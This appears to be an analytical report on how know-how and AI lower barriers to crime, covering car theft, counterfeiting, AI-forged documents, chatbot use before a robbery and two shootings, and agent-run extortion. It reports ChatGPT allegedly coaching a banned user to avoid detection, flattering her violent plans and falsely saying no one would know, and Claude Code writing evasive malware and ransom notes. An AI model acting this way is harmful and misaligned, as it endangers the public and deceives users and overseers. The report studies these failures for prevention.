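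Theft claims also fell for cars without the update. In England, by contrast, when new cars came with steering locks, thieves turned to older cars that had none. The institute suggests that news of the update deterred thieves from stealing both kinds of car. That is plausible, since a thief who often fails may stop trying to steal that make. But the trend may also have faded, or the police may have caught the keenest thieves, and car theft in general was falling too.

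State governments wanted a more thorough repair. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 35 states announced a settlement in which Kia and Hyundai agreed to offer free hardware that protects the ignition and to fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the United States.

In 2025 Americans reported 659,880 stolen vehicles, 23 per cent fewer than the year before and one of the lowest totals on record, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). Thefts of Kias and Hyundais fell for the third year running. But the Hyundai Elantra was still the country's most stolen model, with 21,732 thefts, according to BriefGlance's *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Plummet to Historic Lows in 2025* (2026). Rivera (2026) reported in *Delano drivers warned as Hyundai and Kia models remain targets for theft* that police in Delano, California, were still warning owners in July 2026.

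Brantingham and his colleagues expect the thefts to continue for as long as the cars last. Toyota fitted immobilisers to the Camry from 1992 and Honda to the Civic from 2001, but thieves went on stealing the older versions for another 20 to 30 years. Clark (2026) reports in *Researchers Say 'Kia Boys' Crime Spree Could Last Into The 2040s* that, on that pattern, thefts of vulnerable Sonatas in Los Angeles will not fall below 100 a year until 2039. Brantingham expects the thefts to shift towards poorer neighbourhoods, where people keep old cars longer.

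### Why know-how was enough

Apart from knowing the method, thieves already had almost everything they needed. The method took little skill, and Safety Research & Strategies complained that children without technical training could defeat a car's protection in under two minutes. The tools were cheap and ordinary. More than eight million cars shared the weakness, so a thief rarely had to look far for one, and the chance of getting caught was low. The reward came at once, and thieves didn't have to find a buyer. In routine activity theory's terms, learning the method turned a parked car into a suitable target.

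Of the steps described earlier, people who wanted to steal these cars lacked only the method, which they could learn from a video or a friend. Few crimes are like this. A would-be counterfeiter or poisoner usually still has several hard steps left after learning the method. The updated Kias are a small test of this point, because thieves tried the same instructions on them and failed more often.

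An unrestricted assistant would add little to the theft of these cars, because anyone can already find out how to steal them. It could do much more harm if it could discover an unpublicised weakness in a common product and explain it to anyone who asked. Kia and Hyundai sold vulnerable cars for about a decade before the thefts took off, and other products may well have similar faults.

Fixing the cars has a clear advantage over hiding the theft method, because it works no matter where the thief learned the method. But it takes time. The software arrived about two and a half years after claims began to rise, owners had to bring in their cars one by one, and many didn't. Factory-fitted immobilisers would have prevented most of these thefts, even with the method public.

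## Counterfeit money and the checks built into printers and software

Kia and Hyundai could have protected the cars that thieves wanted. Central banks have long protected their banknotes, and they have also persuaded manufacturers to build protection into the tools people use to copy them.

Forging a convincing note used to take years of training and a printing press. The boy in Leinster's story needs neither, because his logic designs a counterfeiting device for him. Fifty years later, real teenagers could forge notes with a home computer, a scanner and an inkjet printer. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing published as *Counterfeiting Using Personal Computers* (1998), the chairman, Michael Castle, said that 40 per cent of American families already owned a good enough computer and that a suitable printer cost as little as 200 dollars. People also exchanged images of notes over the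 internet, so someone who knew nothing about graphics could print what a more skilled person had prepared.

### The new counterfeiters

The Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting in the United States, told the hearing that inkjet printers had produced 0.5 per cent of counterfeit money in fiscal year 1995, 19 per cent in 1997 and 43 per cent in the first five months of 1998. Growth then slowed. A US government *Deterrence Fact Sheet* gives the digital share as nearly 40 per cent in 2002. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) cites Secret Service figures showing that inkjet and laser printers accounted for nearly 60 per cent by about 2013. The three sources' figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but most of the change evidently happened within a few years.

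The total amount of counterfeit money barely changed at first. The Secret Service's figures for 1995 imply a total of about 35 million dollars, and in 1997 counterfeiters passed slightly less than 32 million. Home printing was then replacing older methods and adding little to the overall loss.

It did change who committed the crime. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a study from the US National Academies, sorts counterfeiters into five classes:

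| Class | Typical person | Tools | How the notes reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | An unusually motivated individual | Handwork | In person, a few at a time |
| Opportunist | A young adult, usually alone | Home office equipment | In person or through friends |
| Petty criminal | Any age, usually alone | Home equipment and special materials | In person or through associates |
| Professional criminal | Someone trained in printing, often in a group | Presses and high-end printers | Through criminal networks |
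| State-sponsored | A professional in a large organisation | The same processes a government uses | Through legal and illegal networks, often by people who don't know |

The opportunists are newcomers to counterfeiting, with a median age of perhaps 18. They print a few notes when they want them and learn from internet searches, whereas earlier counterfeiters learned from engravers and press operators. In 1995, fewer than 20 per cent of the counterfeiting operations that the authorities shut down used digital equipment. By 2001, 93 per cent did, but digital fakes still made up less than half of the counterfeit money, so most of these operations must have been small. In the fiscal year 2005, opportunists and petty criminals passed about 31 million counterfeit dollars in the United States, professionals about 24 million and state-backed counterfeiters 1.4 million.

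The law was slow to adapt. Federal guidelines in the 1990s based sentences partly on the value of the fakes, which meant lighter sentences for people who printed only what they needed and never held a large stock. The Secret Service's witness said that investigators rarely seized more than 2,000 dollars in cases involving computers, and that an offender who accepted responsibility might get probation. One man arrested in Virginia was pleased that he might face federal charges, because he knew the guidelines were lenient.

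### Software that won't open a banknote

In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised work on a system to deter people from counterfeiting money with personal computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group developed the system and still runs it. The group consists of 36 central banks and note-printing authorities, according to its page *About CBCDG*. The system relies on a digital watermark in the note's design. The company Digimarc makes the watermark under a contract that runs to the end of 2029, Currency News reports. When a copier or program detects the watermark, it stops and alerts the user. Manufacturers adopt the system voluntarily, and the central banks supplied the code free of charge under confidentiality agreements, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004).

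The detector works much like an AI model's refusal, but its task is easier because central banks mark their own notes. The software only has to recognise a mark and doesn't have to infer what the user intends.

Adobe added the detector to a version of its image editor, Photoshop, released in October 2003, but didn't announce it. The public found out in January 2004, after a customer complained in an online forum that the program behaved strangely when he opened an image of a 20-dollar bill. Adobe's product director said that international bankers had asked for secrecy and that the average customer would never encounter the feature, according to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*. In correspondence published by the EFF, a digital-rights group, an Adobe employee drafts a reply to the forum and asks for approval before posting it.

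Customers complained of censorship and feared that Adobe would later block other images, such as copyrighted or adult material. Stephen Burns, who led a Photoshop users' group in San Diego, objected to putting a government's powers into a commercial product. The security expert Gene Spafford thought Adobe should have told its customers about the technology prominently, and he wondered how closely the company had been allowed to examine code it hadn't written. Another security expert, Bruce Schneier, praised the technology.

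Spafford's complaint seems the strongest. Secrecy about how the detector works makes it harder to defeat, but everyone already knows why central banks don't want people to copy money. The banks could have announced that the detector existed without revealing much, unlike the officials who banned Asimov's chronoscope.

The detector also blocks some lawful work. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* states that some countries allow people to reproduce banknotes for specific purposes, while others treat any reproduction as a crime. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*, for example, sets out conditions for images of its notes, including limits on their size. An illustrator who meets every condition may still be unable to open a detailed image in Photoshop. This inconveniences few people, and it is easier to tolerate because the detector blocks only one kind of picture.

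### Spending the fakes

A counterfeiter makes no profit until somebody accepts the note. Judson (2025), in the Federal Reserve study *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, explains why passing counterfeit notes is difficult on a large scale. Anyone who has taken a bad batch becomes wary of its supplier, and shops and police warn each other, so the counterfeiter has to spread the notes ever more widely. Small counterfeiters spend theirs one at a time, usually face to face with a cashier who may look closely.

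Banknotes have features that people can see or feel, such as a watermark, a security thread and ink that changes colour. At the time of the 1998 hearing, scanners and printers couldn't reproduce the features of the newest American notes. People can catch even excellent fakes by touch. The first person to notice the "supernote", a near-perfect copy that the US government attributes to North Korea, was an experienced cash handler who thought it felt wrong.

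These features help only if people check them, and many don't. The Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* reports that some of the fakes found in Germany in 2025 had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them. Judson adds that some shops tell their staff to accept suspicious notes, because a fight at the counter would cost more than losing the money.

The National Research Council used a simple model to compare two imaginary banknote features. Feature A is easy to imitate but also easy to check, so it prevents 10 per cent of counterfeit production and 90 per cent of attempts to spend the fakes. Feature B is hard to imitate and hard to check, so these percentages are reversed. If counterfeiters would otherwise print 100 notes, they print 90 with A and 10 with B, and in both cases get 9 past the first cashier. But the next person who tries to spend one of those 9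 will probably fail with A and succeed with B. The council calculated that B therefore leaves about three times as much counterfeit money in circulation.

The council invented these numbers and warned against basing policy on the model before anyone had tested it. The advantage of feature A is also smaller than it looks, because A does more to protect confidence in the currency than to reduce the public's losses. Each fake costs the public its face value once, when the last holder discovers it, so nine fakes cause the same loss however many times they change hands.

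### Which defence deserves the credit

Counterfeits are now rare in all three of the major currencies for which recent official figures exist here:

- **Dollar:** Judson estimates that about one note in 80,000 in the United States is counterfeit, and at most one in 40,000.
- **Euro:** The authorities withdrew 444,000 fakes in 2025, 20 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That is 14 for every million genuine notes.
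- **Pound:** The Bank of England removed about 200,000 fakes in 2025, or roughly 40 per million. The number had doubled from 99,000 in 2024, the lowest in more than 30 years, as the retailers' association Bira (2026) reports.

Judson's estimate, which makes the dollar look best, is not directly comparable with the European figures. It covers the fakes circulating at one moment, while the European figures count those found over a year. Counterfeiters passed 102 million fake dollars in the United States in fiscal year 2023. If half of all dollars are abroad, as Judson assumes for simplicity, that is about 89 dollars for every million in domestic circulation, which is worse than the pound or the euro. Even so, that is only 30 cents per resident.

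The software detector has little visible effect in these figures. The Federal Reserve found 56.7 suspected fakes per million 100-dollar notes in 1996, the year a new design came out, and 21.1 in 2004, when Photoshop had contained the detector for only about a year. By 2023 the rate was 7.6. Professionals, who depend less on home software, make most of the fake 100-dollar notes. If the detector had kept many amateurs out, the share of fakes made on home equipment should have fallen after 2003, but it rose. It might have risen further without the detector, and nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

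Judson attributes the decline partly to better notes and public education. The Bank of England attributes the fall in counterfeiting since 2019 to polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper ones, police work and the move to electronic payments. Neither mentions the software. The National Research Council says that such blocks "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but offers no figures. Its guess is reasonable, since a bored 18-year-old may well give up at the first obstacle, as Germany's impulsive motorcycle thieves did. Most of the credit probably belongs to the notes themselves and to the trouble and risk of spending fakes.

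Counterfeiters can keep copying an older, easier design while it remains valid. Britain removed that option by withdrawing its paper notes, much as German car thieves could no longer pick cars without steering locks once every car had one. The United States leaves old notes valid, and in 1998 home counterfeiters had their best results with older designs. New designs also take years. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Redesign* schedules a new 10-dollar note for 2026 and a new 100-dollar note for 2034.

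### Documents nobody can touch

Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept a photograph or scan of an identity document from a new customer. The person checking it can't feel the paper or tilt it to see the ink change colour, so a forger only has to produce a convincing picture.

Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, used to make such pictures by hand, and a good one could take him a week. In *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, Cox (2026) describes how Nazarenko sped this up with templates, then built a website called OnlyFake that filled in the customer's details automatically. He later added generative AI. Buyers paid about 15 dollars and needed none of his skill. Ordinary automation had removed much of the work before the AI, and it is unclear how much the AI added.

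OnlyFake produced at least 10,000 fake documents and sold packages of up to 1,000, according to *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026). Its creator, Nazarenko, agreed to forfeit 1.2 million dollars in proceeds. At 15 dollars per document, that sum would represent 80,000 documents, so the true number may be much higher. He faced up to 15 years in prison, but the judge decided the year he had already served was enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

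A criminal can submit 1,000 fake passports online from home but would have to find many people to accept 1,000 counterfeit banknotes. Having an upload rejected is also less risky than making a cashier suspicious. AU10TIX's *AI-Generated Identity Fraud Dominates Financial Services* (2026) reports that 3.89 per cent of the identity checks in its data were confirmed fraud attempts, and that the main methods were AI-made identities and altered documents. AU10TIX sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in making the threat look large.

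The methods for faking receipts have changed as rapidly as those for faking banknotes did in the 1990s. AppZen, whose software checks expense claims, found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025. By mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. But the figure covers only 1,471 receipts worth 148,143 dollars, from 745 employees at 174 companies. An AppZen founder quoted in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* says fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts. The change in share shows that cheats have switched tools, but not whether there are more of them.

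*Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense Receipts* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey by Emburse, another expense-software company, in which four in ten US employees had used AI to generate a fake receipt. That is hard to reconcile with AppZen's tiny numbers unless most fakes escape detection or the survey greatly overstates the practice.

Nobody seems to publish a count of AI-made cheques, and the nearest evidence concerns invoices. The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* describes criminals who invent suppliers, with AI-made tax forms and websites, and bill companies for work nobody did. It notes that consumer products such as ChatGPT may have guardrails, but many open-source and black-market tools have none.

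A detector like Photoshop's would be difficult to build for receipts and invoices, because millions of businesses issue them in any format they like, whereas a few central banks issue all banknotes and can mark every one. OpenAI instead adds metadata to its images showing that ChatGPT made them, according to a company statement reported in PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses*. This can't identify fakes made with tools that add no such metadata. Software can also look for inconsistencies in lighting or texture, according to *Expenses fraud*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, though better image generators may leave fewer of them.

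A more durable check is to compare the document with something the forger doesn't control, such as a card statement or the person whose name is on it. Bureau of AI's *South Carolina woman arrested after allegedly using an AI-made fake driver's license* (2026) describes a case in Washington state in which a woman allegedly used a stolen identity and a licence she had made with AI to apply for finance on a pickup truck worth more than 70,000 dollars. The identity's real owner received an alert about the application, and sheriff's deputies detained the woman when she returned to the dealership to complete the purchase.

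## Robbery and murder planned with ChatGPT

OnlyFake's customers received a finished fake, but someone who plans a robbery or a shooting with ChatGPT gets only text and still has to carry out the crime. Three cases are documented well enough to ask what that text contributed: a bank robbery in Omaha, Nebraska, and mass shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Only the robber has pleaded guilty. The Florida suspect has not yet stood trial, and most of what the public knows about the Tumbler Ridge chats comes from people who are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

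A chatbot can give an offender facts, help with a plan, or encouragement. Search engines also supply facts, so comparing the two on that point is fairly simple, but they don't produce encouragement such as a message that the user will be famous.

### A bank robber with his face uncovered

On 10 February 2026, Deron Lewis-Payne, 23, threatened two employees of an Omaha bank with a pistol and left with about $9,175. He spent some of it on clothes and shoes at a shopping mall. Ripoli (2026) reports in *Chiede a ChatGPT come rapinare una banca, poi viene arrestato* that cameras had clearly filmed his face, clothes and car. When investigators found him, he admitted driving the car, denied the robbery, and agreed to let them search his phone.

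On it they found conversations in which he had asked ChatGPT how quickly the police respond to calls, and about his gun and ammunition. Kun.uz's *ChatGPT yordamida bankni oʻmargan amerikalik 10 yilga qamaldi* (2026), which draws on the prosecutors' announcement, adds that he asked how to take apart and repair the pistol, and that he had a previous conviction. He pleaded guilty. According to Amoussou's *États-Unis : 121 mois de prison pour avoir utilisé ChatGPT pour un braquage* (2026), he was sentenced on 13 August to 121 months in federal prison.

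The press accounts list his questions but not the answers, so ChatGPT may have declined some of them. Even full answers would probably have told him little he couldn't have looked up. Gun owners learn maintenance from manuals and videos, and American cities discuss police response times in public. He used Google Maps to find the way to the bank.

Knowing roughly how long he had may have helped him get out of the bank. But a robber who shows a gun, takes what the staff hand over and leaves at once can often manage that without research. Avoiding capture afterwards was harder, and he failed to do it. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Überfall geht schief* remarks that the AI wasn't much help to him.

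Leinster's logics helped people commit robberies that baffled the police. Lewis-Payne had a far less capable assistant, and he seems to have asked it a few narrow questions while overlooking an obvious weakness in his plan, much as Leinster's preacher forgot to ask about money. An unrestricted assistant given the whole plan would presumably have pointed out the weakness, which might have put him off the robbery.

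### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded five or six more, depending on the report. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder, and he could face the death penalty. Chaney (2026) reports in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* that Ikner's trial will not begin until June 2027.

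The FSU shooting suspect's chats are already public because a television station requested them from the state attorney's office. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes thousands of conversations over a year. He talked about loneliness, dating, Christianity, losing weight and a video game character. ChatGPT told him it couldn't diagnose him, explained the symptoms of depression, and suggested that he see a counsellor. He also asked whether the Oklahoma City bombing was justified. In March 2025 he began asking what counts as terrorism and about the shootings at Columbine and Virginia Tech.

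In April he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his own university, and then how many victims it usually takes to get into the media. When he suggested three or more at Florida State, ChatGPT replied that national coverage would be almost certain.

A few hours before the attack, Ikner asked ChatGPT what happens to school shooters and when the student union is busiest. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* says that ChatGPT appears to have given factual answers, including that the building fills up at lunchtime. According to WLRN (2026), ChatGPT told Ikner how to take the safety off his shotgun three minutes before he fired the first shot at 11:57.

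Florida's attorney general, who has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, says that ChatGPT also advised on which gun and ammunition to use. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave facts anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage harm (*Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI is surely right about most of the facts. A student can see when his student union is crowded, and a shotgun's manual explains the safety. An immediate, clear answer might help someone three minutes from an attack more than usual, though a short video would have served nearly as well. The answer about the safety may not have mattered at all. WKMG says investigators believe the gunman used a shotgun and a handgun, while the Associated Press report *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, published by PBS, says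 he fired a handgun and mentions no other weapon.

The answer about publicity is harder to dismiss. A search engine could have shown Ikner how newspapers covered earlier shootings, but ChatGPT applied that information to his own campus and the number of victims he had proposed. The reply was accurate, and a journalism student might have asked the same question for an essay. To someone who wants attention, though, it confirms that a shooting would bring it. True information can therefore affect a person's motive as well as their ability, which most discussion of dangerous knowledge overlooks. It is unknown whether the answer affected Ikner's motive, since he was already thinking about media coverage when he asked.

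Few of his questions would worry anyone on their own. A friend who had heard them all in order, from the loneliness to the victim count to the busiest hour, would probably have been frightened. One company received all of them. A search engine may hold a similar history, but people don't usually confide in one for a year, as he did with ChatGPT.

### The Tumbler Ridge killings

On 10 February 2026, the day of the Omaha robbery, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, wounded 27 other people, and killed herself. Nobody disputes these facts. Because she died, no court will examine her intentions at a trial, so the contents of her chats have become public by other means.

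In September 2026 Mother Jones published an account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats with ChatGPT without disclosing its sources, as The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) noted. OpenAI tried to keep the logs secret and failed, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. On 8 December survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia filed an amended complaint against the company that quotes the chats. The Associated Press summarized the complaint in a story carried by ABC News, *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). Lawyers chose the quotations from more than a year of conversation to show negligence, so even if every one is exact, they could leave out times when ChatGPT refused requests or urged the shooter to get help.

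According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on firearms and on how to kill more people. It helped her fix a fault in a 3D-printed ammunition magazine, which she is thought to have used at the school. On the day of the attack, it answered a question about the timing of school shootings. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* says she had played out such an attack with the chatbot dozens of times.

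Eight months before the attack, OpenAI flagged her account for discussions of gun violence and shut it down. She signed in with another account and told ChatGPT about the ban. According to the complaint, ChatGPT then coached her on how to avoid detection.

The plaintiffs also say that when OpenAI closed her first account, its own investigators, a team with experience in counterterrorism and threat assessment, urged the company to tell the Canadian police, and that it refused. She had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, which would have helped the police find her. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) also describes an allegation that public relations officials overruled the safety team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for the failure to alert the police. His apology confirms that OpenAI didn't report her, but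 the alleged reasons remain unproved.

She could have found most of the general information about guns and schools with a search engine. But if the complaint is right, ChatGPT also helped her troubleshoot the magazine, which is the kind of practical help Amodei fears for biological weapons, though a magazine is much simpler. A working magazine could have made the attack deadlier. A patient hobbyist on a forum might have solved the same problem, but might also have asked what the magazine was for.

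Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she already had access to firearms, and she may also have had human help. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They say the woman chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave advice, and agreed to livestream the attack and not to call the police, even after learning of the first two killings. If they prove this, ChatGPT's effect on the attack will be even harder to judge.

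### Encouragement

The most disturbing parts of the complaint contain hardly any information. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a message from spring 2025 in which Van Rootselaar said she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly answered that violent thoughts without intent to act are more common than people realise. That reply was defensible, and a counsellor might say the same, because people who feel ashamed may stop talking.

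She then corrected it, writing that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. The next morning she asked whether wanting to be a terrorist was a normal sexual fantasy, and ChatGPT allegedly called such fantasies a "valid fantasy lane". Later, when she said that she had guns and liked playing with explosives, it told her that she was "arming" herself and that this was no longer hypothetical, but it continued the conversation.

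When she asked what would stop her from attacking a shopping mall in Edmonton, it allegedly replied, "I’m not calling the cops. I’m not turning you in." When she pointed out that a bot couldn't, ChatGPT agreed and added, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." This was false, since OpenAI monitored conversations and closed her first account because of what it found. It would be true of an unrestricted assistant, whose users nobody monitors.

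She also asked whether people would idolise her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that she would be "infamous" and "worshipped" once the death toll reached a given figure. It also wrote a fictional news report and a Wikipedia-style article about the killings she had in mind. Unlike the Kia thieves, who had a real audience on social media, she apparently had a chatbot make up the audience's reaction in advance.

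In the formula for expected harm, facts mostly raise the chance of success, while encouragement raises the share of willing people who try and may also make more people willing. For mass shootings, encouragement could well matter more, because in a country with many guns the attack itself takes little expertise. In that case, an AI assistant should be compared with the next best source of encouragement, such as an online group that admires killers or a sympathetic friend, rather than with a search engine.

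Telling a troubled teenager that she will be worshipped is flattery, not frankness. A frank assistant, asked how the public would remember a school shooter, would say that nearly everyone would feel disgust and grief, and that most people would soon forget the name. Whether a model flatters violent people does not necessarily depend on which questions it refuses, and ChatGPT had safeguards throughout. A company could therefore build an assistant that answers every factual question and never cheers anyone on, but it would have to train for that deliberately.

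Van Rootselaar's logs can't show whether the encouragement caused the attack, because they can't show what she would have done if ChatGPT had changed the subject. She brought the fantasies to the chatbot, and she may have kept returning because it played along. More than a year of rehearsal could have made the idea feel normal, or she might have acted sooner without this outlet. Some people probably write out violent fantasies with a chatbot and never hurt anyone.

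### Chat logs as evidence and as warnings

Real investigators look at chat histories and find plenty of evidence there, whereas nobody in Leinster's story searched the tank for people who had asked about robbing banks.

In Omaha, the logs helped show planning, although the case looked strong without them. Accounts differ on what gave Lewis-Payne away. Ripoli credits the phone, while Kun.uz credits the cameras and his brightly coloured clothes. He also threw away some of the money, still in the bank's wrapping, as he tried to flee, and police found the car and most of the clothes at his home. His map search also pointed to the bank, so a robber who uses ordinary online tools instead of a chatbot can leave much the same trail. After the Florida State shooting, OpenAI identified an account it believed was Ikner's and gave the information to the police.

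Chat logs are most useful when someone reads and understands them in time to prevent a crime. The Canadian Press' *B.C. mass shooter displayed 'threat enhancers' used by FBI* (2026) reports that, according to the latest filing, Van Rootselaar's chats contained many "threat enhancers", the FBI's term for signs that make a threat more serious. These signs stand out now because everyone knows about the shooting. Before an attack, a company has to find them among the conversations of people who are writing thrillers, studying history or having a bad week.

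Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. An excellent monitor might catch 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flag one in 10,000 other users. It would produce 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would concern a real plan. Passing every alert to the police would send officers to about 100,000 harmless people and discourage many others from confiding in a chatbot about anything. Human reviewers can reduce the number of alerts passed on, but they will miss some real plans and report some harmless people.

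Even a known threat can be hard to judge. Kun.uz reports that police arrested an American pupil in October 2025 after he asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to kill a classmate during a lesson. The arrest may have prevented a murder, but the pupil said he had only wanted to scare the classmate as a joke.

This defence of the companies works better for Florida State than for Tumbler Ridge. Ikner's questions were scattered through thousands of harmless conversations, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI noticed them before the attack. OpenAI's monitoring had already flagged Van Rootselaar's account. If the complaint is accurate, trained investigators had reviewed it and recommended calling the police, which is what monitoring is supposed to lead to. OpenAI closed the account instead. A ban ends one conversation, but if the user can return under another account,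 the company may know less than before.

Nobody can know what the police would have done with a report in June 2025. They might have spoken to the family about the guns, or found no grounds to act. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had improved how it escalates possible threats and detects people who return after a ban. An unrestricted assistant would remove all of these chances to intervene. If it ran on the user's own computer, the police might still find the logs afterwards, as they did on Lewis-Payne's phone, unless the user had deleted them.

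### Everyone who wasn't caught

Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) lists the publicly known attacks since 2025 in which people allegedly used ChatGPT to dwell on grievances and prepare. Besides the attacks at Florida State and in Tumbler Ridge, the list includes a suicidal bombing with a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and a stabbing by a teenage boy at a school in Finland. The list is short given that more than a billion people use AI.

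These cases are also a badly biased sample. They came to light because somebody died or police caught the offender, and somebody then searched an account. The sample leaves out any robber who got good advice and escaped, though such a success would be the best evidence of uplift. It also leaves out anyone who asked about a murder, read a discouraging answer and dropped the idea. The known offenders may be unusually careless, which would make AI look less useful to criminals than it is. Or journalists may be reporting the few cases with lurid chats and ignoring thousands in which the chatbot refused.

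Chat histories will also turn up in more criminal cases even if chatbots have no effect on crime, because so many people use chatbots. If the United States had as many murders as in 2016, and one killer in ten used a chatbot (an invented share), detectives could find a chat history in roughly 1,700 murder cases a year. Some would contain questions about guns or prison, which detectives twenty years ago would have found in web searches.

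Researchers can avoid part of this bias by asking the dangerous questions themselves, because they then see every refusal as well as every answer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN did this with ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and collected 720 responses. A count of helpful answers measures what a chatbot will disclose, but measuring uplift also requires putting the same questions to a search engine and comparing the results. The testers also have no wish to hurt anyone, so their transcripts are a poor guide to what a chatbot does over a year with a lonely user who wants to hurt someone.

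## Extortion and fraud carried out with AI agents

ChatGPT only answered the Omaha robber's questions, but an agent can carry out much of a computer crime itself. Someone who wants to blackmail a company can tell an agent to break into its network, copy its files and write the ransom note. The agent runs programs, reads the results and tries again when something fails, so the blackmailer needs less skill and much less time.

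### One operator, seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which a criminal used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic says the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

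The agent carried out most of the operation. It looked for vulnerable organisations, helped the operator break into their networks, and collected passwords that gave access to more systems. It wrote malware and disguised it again when the first attempts to hide it failed. It helped decide which files to take, then sorted thousands of stolen records, including medical files and bank details. It also read the victims' financial accounts to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their finances and set a deadline of two or three days. For each victim it drew up a "profit plan" with alternatives, such as selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing the people named in it.

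Most demands were between 75,000 and 500,000 dollars in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

The operator probably had some experience, since they gave the agent standing instructions with their preferred methods and a checklist for each new network. They claimed to be a security tester working under contract. Companies hire such testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The technical work looks much the same as a crime, so a model can't easily distinguish the two from the task alone.

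Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team, and that a complex attack no longer means the attacker is skilled. The case supports the first conclusion much better than the second.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the campaign. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier to recognise this kind of activity, and shared technical traces with partners. The safeguards had failed for a while. But a company that runs an agent on its own servers can see a break-in as it happens, which is much stronger evidence of a crime than the questions Ikner spread across a year of conversations.

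A second case in the same report is better evidence about people without skills. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without it. About 61 per cent of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26 per cent was general programming. Refusals could hardly have stopped this, because the requests were ordinary and only the identity of the people making them made the work fraudulent.

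### A hacker before and after AI

In October 2026 police in Seoul accused seven people of taking 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations over 13 months, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

The alleged ringleader, aged 32, first searched for weak websites with conventional tools and began using AI heavily only at the end of August 2026. Police attribute 60 of the break-ins to AI, all within little more than 40 days, according to *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026). The other 30 or so took about a year. The pace rose from two or three break-ins a month to about ten a week.

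The ringleader's earlier record is a rough guide to what the group would have done without AI, though the ringleader may also have started working longer hours or become less selective about targets. The group chose its later targets indiscriminately, and the full list includes 21 golf courses.

The extra break-ins earned almost nothing. The group demanded 360 million won (about 272,000 dollars) from 38 organisations, and only one paid, handing over 300,000 won (roughly 230 dollars). Using an agent to copy data such as a golf club's membership list doesn't make the club care enough to pay. The people whose records leaked may still suffer, and about 75 of the victims hadn't reported the theft.

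Seoul's police said that large-scale hacking no longer takes a professional group and that AI is lowering the barrier to entry. After a separate series of attacks on banks, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people could now hack with ease "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The suspected ringleader in the Seoul case is a poor example of this because, despite having no computing degree, they had spent three years at a security company breaking into clients' systems to test them.

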